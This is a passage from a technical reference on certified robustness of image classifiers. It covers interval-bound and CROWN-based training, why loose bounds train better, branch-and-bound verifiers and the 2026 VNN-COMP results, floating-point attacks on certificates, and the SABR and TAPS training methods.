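$$\underline m=(1-\beta)\,\underline m_{\text{IBP}}+\beta\,\underline m_{\text{CROWN-IBP}}$$

The interval bound and the linear relaxation bound are both valid lower bounds, so their weighted average is valid too. On MNIST, the weight β on the linear relaxation bound starts at 1 and falls to 0 while ε rises. Training therefore relies on the linear relaxation when interval bounds are loosest, and the final phase is pure IBP.

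CROWN-IBP certified 92.98% of test images at ε = 0.3 and 87.94% at ε = 0.4. With the same architecture and choices of κ, plain IBP reached at most 91.53% and 85.20%. Zhang and colleagues also trained a range of small and medium networks to see how often each method failed. When they left out the clean loss and raised ε quickly, IBP did not converge reliably on every network. With the other settings of κ, CROWN-IBP had lower certified error throughout.

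### Starting with stable bounds

Another way to ease the early phase is to change the network's starting weights. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, calculated how fast interval bounds widen in an untrained network. If each neuron in a layer has n inputs, the affine step multiplies the average width by n times the average absolute weight. The ReLU then halves it on average, so the growth from one layer to the next is

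$$\text{gain}=\frac{n}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|W|$$

Standard initialisation methods choose weights proportional to 1/√n. This keeps ordinary signals at a steady size because positive and negative contributions partly cancel, but widths are never negative and so cannot cancel. With Xavier initialisation, for example, the gain is √n/4, or about 45 for a layer with 32,768 inputs. Shi and colleagues instead draw the weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation √(2π)/n, so the average absolute weight is 2/n and the gain is 1.

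They also found that IBP training switches off too many neurons. A ReLU that stays inactive throughout the ball has an interval of zero width, so it cannot loosen the bounds in later layers, but it also contributes nothing to classification and passes no gradient back. Batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's input to a steady mean and variance, counteracts this. In a CIFAR-10 network trained with a budget of 8/255, 90.57% of neurons were inactive without batch normalisation and 75.90% with it.

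Two extra terms in the loss act while ε is rising. The first penalises layers in which intervals have become too wide:

$$L_{\text{tight}}=\frac{1}{\tau k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\tau-\frac{\Delta_0}{\Delta_i}\Big)$$

Here k is the number of hidden layers, Δᵢ is the average width at layer i, Δ₀ is the width at the input and τ is 0.5. A layer is therefore penalized only if its average width is more than twice the input's. The second term balances active and inactive neurons by comparing their contributions to the layer's mean and variance. Both terms shrink to zero as ε reaches its target.

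With CNN7, this recipe certified 93.10% of test images at 0.3 after 70 passes through the training set, which took about 36 minutes on one graphics card. Plain IBP on the same network and schedule reached 92.39%. At 0.4, the recipe averaged 88.97% over five runs, against 87.97% for plain IBP. Gowal and colleagues' interval bound had certified 84.99% at 0.4 in 2018, so most of the improvement since then came from the better network and training set-up, which plain IBP also used, and about one point came from the new initialisation and penalties.

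### Certified accuracy at 0.3 and 0.4

Later gains at 0.3 have been small. Mao and colleagues retuned plain IBP, with Shi and colleagues' additions, for their 2025 benchmark and reached 93.80%. They found that networks trained with published settings often overfitted, so they increased the penalty on large weights. They also corrected errors in how earlier code computed batch normalisation. The best method in their benchmark, TAPS, reached 93.95%. It uses interval bounds for the first part of the network and an attack on the rest. Melis and colleagues reached 93.98% in 2026 with AD-CERT.

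| Training method | Source | Certified at 0.3 (%) | Certified at 0.4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, interval bound only | Gowal and colleagues | 91.79 | 84.99 |
| IBP, exact solver | Gowal and colleagues | 91.95 | 85.12 |
| CROWN-IBP | Zhang and colleagues | 92.98 | 87.94 |
| IBP with new initialisation and penalties | Shi and colleagues | 93.10 | 88.97 |
| Retuned IBP | Mao and colleagues | 93.80 | – |
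| Retuned CROWN-IBP | Mao and colleagues | 93.90 | – |
| TAPS | Mao and colleagues | 93.95 | – |
| AD-CERT | Melis and colleagues | 93.98 | – |

Retuning plain IBP gained 70 images out of 10,000, while switching from retuned IBP to AD-CERT gained 18. At 0.4, Shi and colleagues list one slightly better result from the same period, 89.39%, for a version of CROWN-IBP that replaces the ReLU with an adjustable activation function.

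At this budget, training for certificates sacrifices little robustness. In Mao and colleagues' benchmark, the IBP network was provably robust on 93.80% of test images, while the network trained with PGD was 93.83% accurate under attack, which is an upper limit on its true robust accuracy. A stronger form of adversarial training reached 95.02% under attack, and Gowal and colleagues measured 96.27% under a long PGD attack for a network trained against attacks at 0.4. Adversarial training may therefore be ahead by one or two points, but nobody has certified those networks.

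### Why do loose bounds train better networks?

Certified training minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a tighter bound should help. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues tested this in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) by training the same networks with five relaxations and certifying each network with the relaxation used to train it. They measured the tightness of each relaxation on one normally trained MNIST network by plotting certified accuracy against the perturbation budget and computing the area under the curve.

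The five relaxations are IBP, CROWN, Wong and Kolter's parallel lines, hBox, and CROWN-IBP with β held at 1 so that it never becomes plain IBP. The hBox relaxation tracks linear dependence exactly until it reaches an unstable ReLU, where it uses an interval instead. The table gives certified accuracy on MNIST at 0.3 for a small convolutional network and a fully connected one.

| Relaxation | Tightness | Convolutional (%) | Fully connected (%) |
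|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8 | 74.0 |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7 | 57.0 |
| CROWN-IBP, β = 1 | 2.15 | 75.4 | 70.5 |
| Parallel lines | 3.00 | 69.8 | 64.2 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2 | 57.3 |

IBP has by far the loosest bounds but gives the best result on both networks. It also did best on colour photographs of house numbers, on CIFAR-10 and on one of two networks for Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. On the other Fashion-MNIST network, CROWN-IBP was ahead by 0.7 points.

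Part of the puzzle disappears when tightness is measured on a network trained with IBP. Zhang and colleagues trained a four-layer network this way and found that, at 0.3, intervals certified 89.32% of the images, CROWN 34.74% and parallel lines 2.23%. CROWN is usually tighter on ordinary networks, but it can be looser than IBP on individual neurons. For example, when a ReLU's input lies between −0.4 and 0.6, CROWN's lower line has slope 1 and allows an output of −0.4. A ReLU never outputs less than 0, and IBP keeps the lower bound there. CROWN may therefore be inaccurate on a network that has adapted to intervals.

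This cannot explain the result for hBox, which is provably at least as tight as IBP on every network. With any weights that IBP training finds, hBox would certify at least as many images as IBP does. Jovanović and colleagues state as a theorem that, with a perfect optimiser, a strictly tighter relaxation cannot give lower certified accuracy. Training with hBox nevertheless lost three points on one network and seventeen on the other, so gradient descent must have found worse weights.

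Zhang and colleagues had suggested another cause, that linear relaxations regularise too strongly. When they trained with Wong and colleagues' method, the weights in one layer stopped growing and began to shrink as ε passed about 0.2, while certified error rose. With CROWN-IBP, the weights kept growing. This explanation and an optimisation problem can both apply to relaxations that are not strictly tighter than IBP.

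### Jumps and curves in the loss

Jovanović and colleagues traced the optimisation problem to two properties of the loss. The first is continuity. Consider a network with one input x between −1 and 1, one adjustable weight w and the output

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x+w)+1$$

For any w between −1 and 1, the lowest output is 1, and IBP gives this exact bound. When w is 0 or below, CROWN uses slope 0 for its lower line and also gets 1. When w is just above 0, it switches to slope 1 and the bound becomes w. The bound therefore drops from 1 to almost 0 as w crosses zero, although the network has barely changed. The gradient is zero immediately to the left of the jump, so an optimiser can't use it to detect the drop. hBox has similar jumps where a ReLU changes from unstable to stable, but IBP and parallel lines have none.

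The second property, sensitivity, measures how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. Jovanović and colleagues shifted the first layer's weights by an amount δ and wrote the output bounds as functions of δ. For IBP, these functions are piecewise linear. The linear relaxations use the slope u/(u − l), which divides one weight-dependent quantity by another, and each further layer combines many such fractions. The result is a ratio of polynomials whose degree can reach 6M² for a network with two hidden layers of M neurons each, or 60,000 when M is 100. This is a worst-case limit, but such functions can have many poor local optima where gradient descent stops.

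The clearest evidence that continuity matters comes from an experiment in which Jovanović and colleagues deliberately loosened IBP by widening every interval before each ReLU. One version added a constant ω on both sides, while in the others the added amount varied between 0 and ω and jumped as the interval's limits changed. The versions with jumps were about equally tight, and all were tighter than the constant one. With ω = 2, the constant version certified 73.4% on MNIST at 0.3. The version with the fewest jumps certified 78.3%, so the benefit of its extra tightness outweighed the harm from its jumps. A version with 300 times as many jumps certified only 24.9%, and one with 1,000 times as many certified 11.3%, the level of a network that always answers "1".

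Nobody has isolated sensitivity in the same way, and the two properties do not fully predict the ranking. CROWN-IBP with β = 1 is both discontinuous and highly sensitive, yet on the fully connected network it beat hBox, which is only discontinuous, by more than 13 points. Jovanović and colleagues acknowledge that how much each property matters depends on the setting. They also tried modifying the tighter relaxations, but improving one property often worsened another, and none of the modified relaxations beat IBP. For instance, keeping CROWN's lower slope at 1 removed the switch between slopes but created a new jump where a ReLU becomes inactive.

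Lee and colleagues (2021) gave a related explanation based on smoothness, or how much the loss varies along the optimiser's path. According to Shi and colleagues, Lee and colleagues optimised the relaxation itself, which tightened the bounds and may also have made the loss easier to descend. Lee and colleagues' method certified 84.58% on MNIST at 0.4, about four points below Shi and colleagues' average. Jovanović and colleagues object that the theory behind the method assumes a continuous loss, so it cannot cover hBox, CROWN or CROWN-IBP. The theory could still apply to parallel lines, which are continuous but also train poorly.

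### Smoothing the loss

If the shape of the loss is what holds tight bounds back, changing that shape should make them useful. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, replaced the loss at the current weights θ with its average over nearby weights:

$$L_\sigma(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[L(\theta+\sigma z)\big]$$

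Here z holds one independent standard normal sample per weight, and σ sets how far the nearby weights scatter around θ. The noise is used only in training, so the finished network has ordinary weights and a deterministic certificate. Balauca and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions on how fast the loss grows, the averaged loss is differentiable everywhere and so has no jumps. In the one-weight example above, averaging with σ = 0.25 turns CROWN's sudden drop into a slope of about −1.1 at w = 0. An optimiser maximising the bound can follow this slope away from the drop.

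The effect depends on the amount of noise. On a small convolutional network, a σ of 0.000001 left a poor local minimum in place, 0.00005 removed it, and 0.0005 made the loss almost flat, so the useful minimum disappeared too.

Nobody can compute the average exactly, so Balauca and colleagues estimated its gradient in two ways. The first, PGPE, evaluates the loss at randomly perturbed weights and needs no gradient of the relaxation. The second, RGS, uses gradients at perturbed weights and runs up to 40 times faster. The table gives the certified accuracies they reported for three relaxations. Their training set-up differs from those above, so these figures can be compared only with each other. DeepPoly is mathematically the same relaxation as CROWN.

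| Relaxation | Ordinary gradient (%) | PGPE (%) | RGS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 91.23 | 87.02 | 90.46 |
| CROWN-IBP | 88.76 | 90.23 | 90.71 |
| DeepPoly | 90.04 | 91.53 | 91.88 |

With ordinary gradients, IBP gives the highest certified accuracy. With either kind of smoothing, tighter relaxations give higher certified accuracy, and IBP gives the lowest. This strongly supports the optimisation explanation, because the relaxations stay the same and only the method of descending the loss changes. Smoothing lowers certified accuracy for IBP, whose loss was already easy to descend.

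The best smoothed result beats ordinary IBP by only 0.65 points, and each training step has to evaluate a computationally demanding relaxation at several sets of weights. Full CROWN takes a lot of memory even when evaluated once per step, and Jovanović and colleagues ran out when they tried to train a four-layer CIFAR-10 network with it. Balauca and colleagues report that the advantage of smoothing grows with depth, but CROWN's bounds also become harder to compute in deeper networks. Mao, Balauca and Vechev all worked on the smoothing method, but in their 2025 benchmark they judged interval bounds the most effective approximation for training.

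## Branch and bound on networks trained against attacks

Compared with networks trained for certificates, networks trained against attacks have much higher clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and withstand more attacks, but verifiers can certify almost none of their predictions. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, measured these differences on four CNN7 networks, each trained against a ten-step PGD attack. A complete verifier ran for up to 600 seconds on each of the first 500 test images.

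| Dataset | Budget | Clean (%) | Under AutoAttack (%) | Certified, first 500 images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 88.23 | 73.26 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 78.16 | 41.62 | 0.0 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 47.18 | 34.17 | 17.4 |
| Downscaled ImageNet | 1/255 | 40.30 | 25.34 | 0.0 |

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the verifier certified the attack-trained network on six of 500 images, or 1.2%. De Palma also trained a CNN7 for certification, using the attack-trained network as a guide, and the same verifier certified it on 64.4% of the same images. This second network was 70.71% accurate under AutoAttack, about 2.5 points below its guide. The attack-trained network may therefore be just as robust, but the verifier proved almost none of its robustness.

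These percentages are rough, because the first 500 images are not always typical. On downscaled ImageNet, De Palma's certifiable network scored 5.6% on them, while networks trained the same way averaged 14.12% on the full validation set. On TinyImageNet, the first 500 images were easier than average, with 32.6% against 27.61%.

In their ten-image tests, Mao and colleagues had certified no images on any dataset, including TinyImageNet. That is compatible with De Palma's 17.4%, since at that rate all ten images would fail about 15% of the time. Larger samples take a long time because every failure uses up the whole time limit. Mao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network withstood attack on 7,241 images at 2/255, and running each one to their limit of 1,000 seconds would have taken 84 days on one machine.

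### Why the proofs fail

The adversarial training loss does not encourage ReLUs to stay active or stay inactive throughout the perturbation ball. Tjeng and colleagues' PGD-trained MNIST network, for example, had more than four times as many unstable ReLUs as a network of the same design trained for the linear bound.

Each unstable ReLU adds an error to the linear relaxation. If its input lies between l and u, then at an input of 0 the true output is 0, but the upper line allows −ul/(u − l). This is 0.5 for a range from −1 to 1, and 5 for a range from −10 to 10. The next layer multiplies these errors by the absolute values of its weights and adds them up. This widens its own ranges, so more of its ReLUs are unstable and each adds a larger error. After several layers, the lower bound on the margin can be far below zero even if the true minimum is well above it.

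A verifier can remove the errors by splitting the problem on the state of each unstable ReLU, but every split may double the number of subproblems. Suppose a verifier can bound 10,000 subproblems per second. In 1,000 seconds it can bound ten million, slightly more than 2²³, which is enough to check every combination of states for only 23 ReLUs. A computer twice as fast could handle 24. Real searches do better when the bounds are already fairly tight, because they can then often discard a whole group of combinations at once.

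The difficulty of verifying a network depends on how it is built as well as on the function it computes. In the small network from the first section, ReLU(x + 1) is stable for x between −0.5 and 0.5. Replacing it with 1 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) gives the same values on that interval but introduces two unstable ReLUs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a program, Relusplitter, that makes stable neurons unstable throughout a network without changing its outputs. The competition uses the altered networks as harder test cases.

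### From an attack to optimised bounds

A team led by Huan Zhang and Xiangru Zhong at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign maintains α,β-CROWN, the most successful verifier in the competition. Verifiers of this kind usually start with an attack such as PGD. If the attack fails, they compute a quick lower bound with CROWN, which is enough to certify easy images.

For the remaining images, α-CROWN tightens the bound without splitting anything. CROWN gives the lower line under an unstable ReLU a slope of 0 or 1, but the best slope α may lie in between, depending on the rest of the network. Take the margin

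$$m(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)+0.6,\qquad -0.4\le x\le 0.6$$

The second ReLU is stable, so the margin is ReLU(x) − 0.5x + 0.1, and its minimum is 0.1, at x = 0. Replacing the first ReLU with its lower line αx gives

$$m(x)\ \ge\ (\alpha-0.5)\,x+0.1$$

CROWN uses a slope of 1 because 0.6 is larger than 0.4, and the bound falls to −0.1 at x = −0.4. With a slope of 0, it falls to −0.2 at x = 0.6. A slope of 0.5 cancels x and gives 0.1, the exact minimum.

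In a large network, α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent on the bound. It also adjusts the slopes used to compute the limits on hidden neurons, since narrower limits make the triangles in later layers smaller. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time. However, even the best slopes can't give a tighter bound than Salman and colleagues' barrier allows.

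### Splitting on a ReLU

If the optimised bound is still negative, the verifier uses branch and bound. It picks an unstable ReLU and makes two subproblems, one in which the ReLU's input is at least 0 and one in which it is at most 0. The ReLU is linear in both, so it no longer needs the triangle relaxation. The verifier bounds each subproblem, drops any with a positive bound and splits the others again. If none are left, the prediction is certified.

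Even interval bounds become exact on the small network from the first section after one split. Its margin is ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), with x between −0.5 and 0.5, and intervals alone gave a lower bound of 0. Split at x = 0, where the second ReLU changes state:

- For x from −0.5 to 0, the first term is between 0.5 and 1 and the second is 0, so the margin is at least 0.5.
- For x from 0 to 0.5, the first term is between 1 and 1.5 and the second is between 0 and 0.5, so the margin is at least 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

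The lower of the two bounds is 0.5, the true minimum. The interval bound on the right half is still loose, since the margin there is always 1, but verification only requires each bound to be positive.

In this example, splitting on the ReLU also halves the range of the input. With 3,072 inputs, halving the range of one colour value changes very little, but fixing a ReLU directly removes a source of error. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research agency CEA, splits on inputs for small problems and on ReLUs for larger networks.

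### Carrying the split through the network

When branch and bound splits on a hidden ReLU, one subproblem contains only the images for which that neuron's input z is at least 0. CROWN's last step still minimises a linear function over the whole ball, so the bound may be negative because of images that belong to the other subproblem.

β-CROWN takes the condition into account with a multiplier β, a number that must not be negative. For the subproblem in which z is at least 0,

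$$\min_{x'\in B,\ z(x')\ge 0} m(x')\ \ \ge\ \ \min_{x'\in B}\big(m(x')-\beta\,z(x')\big)$$

The inequality holds because βz is never negative on images that satisfy the condition, so subtracting it cannot raise the margin. On images that violate the condition, z is negative and subtracting βz raises the value, so these images are less likely to determine the minimum.

In the α-CROWN example, suppose the verifier splits on ReLU(x) and takes the half where x is at least 0, so the margin is 0.5x + 0.1. Minimising this over the whole interval gives −0.1 at x = −0.4, which is outside this half. If the verifier subtracts βx with β = 0.5, the expression becomes 0.5x + 0.1 − 0.5x = 0.1, the exact minimum for this half. In the other half, the margin is −0.5x + 0.1 and x is at most 0, so the verifier adds βx instead, and β = 0.5 gives 0.1 again.

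With only one input, the verifier could have shortened the interval. But a hidden neuron's input depends on thousands of colour values, and the part of the ball where it is positive has no simple shape. With the multiplier, the verifier doesn't have to describe that shape. The multiplier adds one term to the backward pass, and the verifier improves all the multipliers and slopes together by gradient ascent. This needs no linear programming solver, so a graphics card can process many subproblems at once. Once a subproblem has fixed the state of every ReLU, the network is linear there and the best multipliers give the exact minimum. The method is therefore complete if it has enough time.

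### Cutting planes

α,β-CROWN can also add cutting planes, or cuts, which are linear inequalities that hold for the real network but not everywhere in the relaxation. In the earlier example of Salman and colleagues' barrier, the margin was a + 0.2 − b, where a and b are separate copies of ReLU(x), and the relaxation gave a bound of −0.05. The inequality b ≤ a holds for every input, and adding it raises the bound to 0.2, the true value. GCP-CROWN, another component, gives each cut its own multiplier, just as β-CROWN does for splits.

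BICCOS, another component, derives cuts from subproblems that the search has already finished. As in Tjeng and colleagues' integer program, each ReLU has a switch δ that is 1 when the ReLU is active and 0 when it is inactive. If the verifier has proved that the prediction is safe whenever ReLU 3 is active and ReLU 7 is inactive, the inequality δ₃ − δ₇ ≤ 0 excludes this combination from the rest of the search. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN can also pass the problem to a mixed-integer solver, along with the tight limits from α-CROWN.

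De Palma describes how other leading verifiers have converged on the same design, which combines fast linear bounds with multipliers for the extra constraints. MN-BaB, which Mao and colleagues used, also adds constraints that each involve several neurons. The certified accuracies in De Palma's table come from a third framework, OVAL, whose bounds are like those of α,β-CROWN. Two strong verifiers that use similar methods therefore failed on the attack-trained networks.

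### The 2026 verification competition

VNN-COMP runs verifiers on cloud machines of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns ten points, and an incorrect result loses 150. The organisers scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100, then add up each tool's scores across benchmarks. In the 2026 main track, α,β-CROWN came first out of 13 tools with 2,344.0 points. Vibecheck came second with 2,278.6, though its developers wrote it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code.

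The table shows how many cases five of the tools proved on the benchmarks whose image classifiers are most similar to the networks in this reference. SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that runs PGD, CROWN and α-CROWN but does no splitting.

| Benchmark | Cases | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, residual networks | 200 | 127 | 125 | 104 | 88 | 0 |
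| TinyImageNet, residual network | 200 | 139 | 139 | 100 | 75 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 111 | 63 | 70 | – |
| CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, certified training | 60 | 27 | 22 | 16 | 6 | 0 |

On CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, splitting and cuts seem decisive. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SuperSimple, because it ran without a graphics card and because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the first three benchmarks, had removed the images that plain CROWN could prove robust. On the Relusplitter benchmark, which was not filtered this way, SuperSimple solved 52 of 120 cases, while α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all of them.

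The vision transformers are the closest match to De Palma's attack-trained networks. One of the two was trained only with PGD, and the other with PGD and a very small weight on interval bounds. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 cases within 100 seconds each, so verification sometimes works on attack-trained networks. But the perturbation budget was only 1/255, and the team had kept the transformers shallow and narrow to make verification feasible.

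A verifier can run out of time even on networks trained for certification. For the last benchmark in the table, Konstantin Kaulen trained six networks with a loss that combines attacks and interval bounds, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 cases, most of them from the two CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255. A standard CNN7 had a certified accuracy of 66.04% with 658 images undecided, and a wider version had 60.28% with 1,433 undecided. The true robust accuracy could therefore be as high as 72.62% for the standard network and 74.61% for the wider one, so the wider network may be more robust despite its lower certified accuracy.

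### Wrong answers

In the competition, a tool loses points for a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, and received full marks. Its proofs may all be correct, but the scores cannot confirm this. The benchmark's designers had removed most of the images on which an attack succeeds, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers.

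SoundnessBench, a benchmark from the same team, tests for false proofs directly, using artificial cases with counterexamples that PGD is unlikely to find. SuperSimple's attack found none, while α,β-CROWN found 45 and Vibecheck 39. NeuralSAT, the third-best tool by number of cases proved, received eight penalties on this benchmark. α,β-CROWN received one, its only penalty in the main track. Ladner and colleagues count missing or invalid counterexamples together with false proofs, so the penalties alone do not show which kind of mistake a tool made.

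### Rounding errors

Rounding can also make a verifier wrong about a deployed network. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, evaluating 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gives 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. Changing the order to 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used floating-point rounding errors to refute certificates from MIPVerify, Tjeng and colleagues' complete verifier. They attacked MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks trained against PGD, without changing the weights. They first darkened an image until the verifier only just certified it, so that a further brightness change of less than one part in ten million would have lost the certificate. They then used the verifier to find the point with the lowest margin in the L-infinity ball around that image, and made tiny random changes near that point, staying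 inside the ball, until rounding errors made the network misclassify the image.

The effort needed to find such an image suggests that few ordinary test images are at risk. An attacker who can choose the weights has a much easier task. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) added neurons to an MNIST network that compute sums like the one above and, depending on the result, switch the network to wrong answers. One altered network was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% accurate in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, running in PyTorch on a graphics card, was 0.11% accurate when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% accurate in batches of ten, because the batch size changed the order of addition.

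Szász and colleagues tested ten verifier set-ups, including β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN and MN-BaB. Each missed the hidden behaviour in at least two of the altered networks. One of the missed networks never showed the behaviour in the eight computing environments they tried, but could under a different order of addition. More precise arithmetic inside the verifier would not solve the problem, because the verifier would still analyse an ideal network rather than the program that runs. Interval bounds would be reliable if they matched the deployed program's exact precision and order of operations, but on parallel hardware the order can vary from run to run.

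### Certificates for the deployed network

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured how much rounding matters for networks that nobody has tampered with. The certificates use a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the margin can change as the input moves. The budgets apply to the Euclidean length of the change, so the numbers don't carry over directly to L-infinity budgets. For ordinary MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, Murray found no test image whose certificate rounding could overturn at the usual budgets. Counterexamples existed for specially constructed images, but at budgets of about two millionths or less.

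Murray then added a constant of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network, and subtracted its effect in the output layer. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic the large numbers cause large rounding errors. The network was still 98.33% accurate and the certifier still certified 9,549 test images, but a search found counterexamples for 24 of them. A similar change to the CIFAR-10 network exposed 370 false certificates, 7.9% of the total.

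To prevent this, Murray calculates how far rounding could move the outputs for any input in the ball, and issues a certificate only if the margin also covers this error. The new check rejected every certificate that the searches had refuted. It reduced certified accuracy only slightly on most of the networks, though more on CIFAR-10. So far it covers only fully connected networks, not convolutional ones such as CNN7.

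Before 2026, VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a case, another could refute it, and both would count as correct. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample must lie exactly within the input limits. It can overturn another tool's proof only if a fixed reference program also computes a wrong answer for it, with no tolerance. The organisers acknowledge that the reference program rounds, so borderline cases still depend on the software they chose.

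George and colleagues address the mismatch between the network a verifier analyses and the one that runs. Their system, TorchLean, uses the same definition of the network to run it and to check certificates. An outside solver such as α,β-CROWN can propose a certificate, which the proof assistant Lean checks against that definition before accepting it. The proof does not cover the code that runs on graphics cards, where the order of addition changed in Szász and colleagues' experiments.

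## CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and losses that mix attacks with interval bounds

Training with interval bounds reduces accuracy only slightly on MNIST but substantially on CIFAR-10, even at the small budget of 2/255. Mao and colleagues trained CNN7 with plain IBP and got 67.49% clean accuracy and 55.99% certified accuracy. The same architecture reaches a clean accuracy of 91.27% with ordinary training and 88.67% with adversarial training.

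A stronger verifier could certify at most 11 more of the 10,000 test images for the IBP network, because the network is only 56.10% accurate under attack. Of the 4,401 images without a certificate, the network misclassifies 3,251 even without a perturbation. Later methods therefore weaken the interval part of the training loss, which makes the networks more accurate but leaves more of the proof to the verifier.

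### How interval bounds constrain the weights

Suppose an input affects an output through two active neurons, and the products of the weights along the two paths are 3 and −2. The contributions partly cancel, so changing the input by ε moves the output by ε. IBP ignores the cancellation and gives a bound of 5ε, which would be exact only if both products had the same sign. Training with IBP can reduce this overestimate by aligning signs or shrinking weights, but either change restricts what the network can compute.

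Mao and colleagues measured this restriction with propagation tightness, the ratio of the best possible radius to the interval radius in a local linear approximation of the network. The tightness in the example is 1/5. At the smaller budgets on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, methods with lower tightness consistently had higher certified accuracy, and the best networks had a tightness close to 0. The relationship was much less clear at the larger budgets. So at 2/255, a network can have very loose interval bounds and still be certifiable with other methods.

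*Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022) showed that the looseness also depends on the size of the box. A linear layer multiplies every radius by a fixed amount, typically between 10 and 100 in the paper's networks, but how much a ReLU shrinks the average radius depends on the size of the box. Shi and colleagues had assumed that a ReLU's input interval is as likely to be centred above 0 as below it, in which case the ReLU would halve the average radius whatever the size of the box. In trained networks, more of the centres are below 0 than above it.

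If four ReLUs receive intervals of radius 0.5, three centred at −1 and one at 1, the first three output 0 and the fourth outputs an interval of radius 0.5, so the average output radius is 0.125. If the input radius is 1.5 instead, the first three output values from 0 to 0.5 and the fourth outputs values from 0 to 2.5, so the average output radius is 0.5. Tripling the input radius therefore quadruples the average output radius. Müller and colleagues proved that the average output radius grows faster than the input radius whenever negative centres outnumber positive ones in this way. Shrinking the input box to a tenth of its size can therefore shrink the final interval by much more than a factor of ten.

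### Attacks on hidden layers

In 2020, Balunović and Vechev presented COLT, which runs the attack on hidden values inside the network. COLT first uses a convex relaxation to propagate the whole ball through the early layers. This gives a region that contains every combination of hidden values an attacker could produce, plus some that no image in the ball produces. COLT then searches the region for a point with a high loss and trains the later layers on it, so they learn to tolerate some of the relaxation's errors as well as real perturbations.

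A simpler method from 2022, IBP-R, keeps the ordinary attack on the image but adds a penalty for unstable ReLUs, those whose inputs have interval bounds l < 0 and u > 0. The penalty is proportional to u|l|, which is twice the area of the triangle in the linear relaxation, so lowering the penalty makes the network easier to verify. In four runs by De Palma, IBP-R networks averaged 79.55% clean accuracy and 60.84% certified accuracy. They were about 12 points more accurate on clean images than Mao and colleagues' IBP network, and easier to certify than adversarially trained networks.

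### A small box around an attack point

Müller and colleagues' method, SABR, still trains with interval bounds but computes them on a much smaller box. It first runs PGD to find a point x_adv with a high loss. It then chooses a box whose radius is a fraction λ of the budget and moves the centre just far enough from the attack point for the box to fit inside the original ball:

$$x_c=\Pi_{B(x,(1-\lambda)\varepsilon)}(x_{\text{adv}}),\qquad L_{\text{SABR}}=L_{\text{cert}}\ \text{on}\ B(x_c,\lambda\varepsilon)$$

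Here Π moves each value to the nearest allowed value, and L_cert is the interval loss from the previous sections. Suppose a colour value is 0.5, the budget is 2/255, λ is 0.1 and the attack raises the value by the full 2/255. The small box then covers increases from 1.6/255 to 2/255. It spans a tenth of the ball's width along each of the 3,072 inputs, so its volume is 10⁻³⁰⁷² times the ball's.

Setting λ to 1 gives IBP training, and as λ approaches 0 the method becomes adversarial training. For values in between, the interval margin is roughly the margin at the centre of the box minus a radius that measures how far the bounds spread. Müller and colleagues call the margin at the centre an accuracy term and the radius a robustness term. A smaller box reduces the radius, so training can use more of the network's capacity to separate the classes.

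The bound on the small box doesn't cover the rest of the ball, where the true worst point may lie. At 2/255, SABR also shrinks the output interval of every ReLU by a factor of 0.8, so its bound may fail even inside the small box. Mao and colleagues used a λ of 0.1 and trained with a budget of 3/255. Their SABR network had 77.86% clean accuracy and 63.61% certified accuracy, both far higher than with IBP.

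### Intervals first, then an attack

TAPS combines the two kinds of training at different depths. It applies interval bounds to the first part of the network to compute a box containing every hidden value that inputs in the perturbation ball can produce. PGD then searches this box for the values that most increase the loss when passed through the rest of the network. The box is too large, which tends to make the estimated loss too high. The search may miss the worst point in the box, which makes the estimate too low and partly cancels the first error.

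COLT had already attacked a relaxed hidden layer, but its training did not connect the gradients of the layers before and after it. TAPS uses a gradient connector to pass the gradient at the attack point back to the bounds of the box. This trains both parts of the network jointly, so the early layers can learn to produce boxes that lead to a lower worst-case loss. *TAPS* (2023) reports much more precise estimates of this loss than earlier methods gave.

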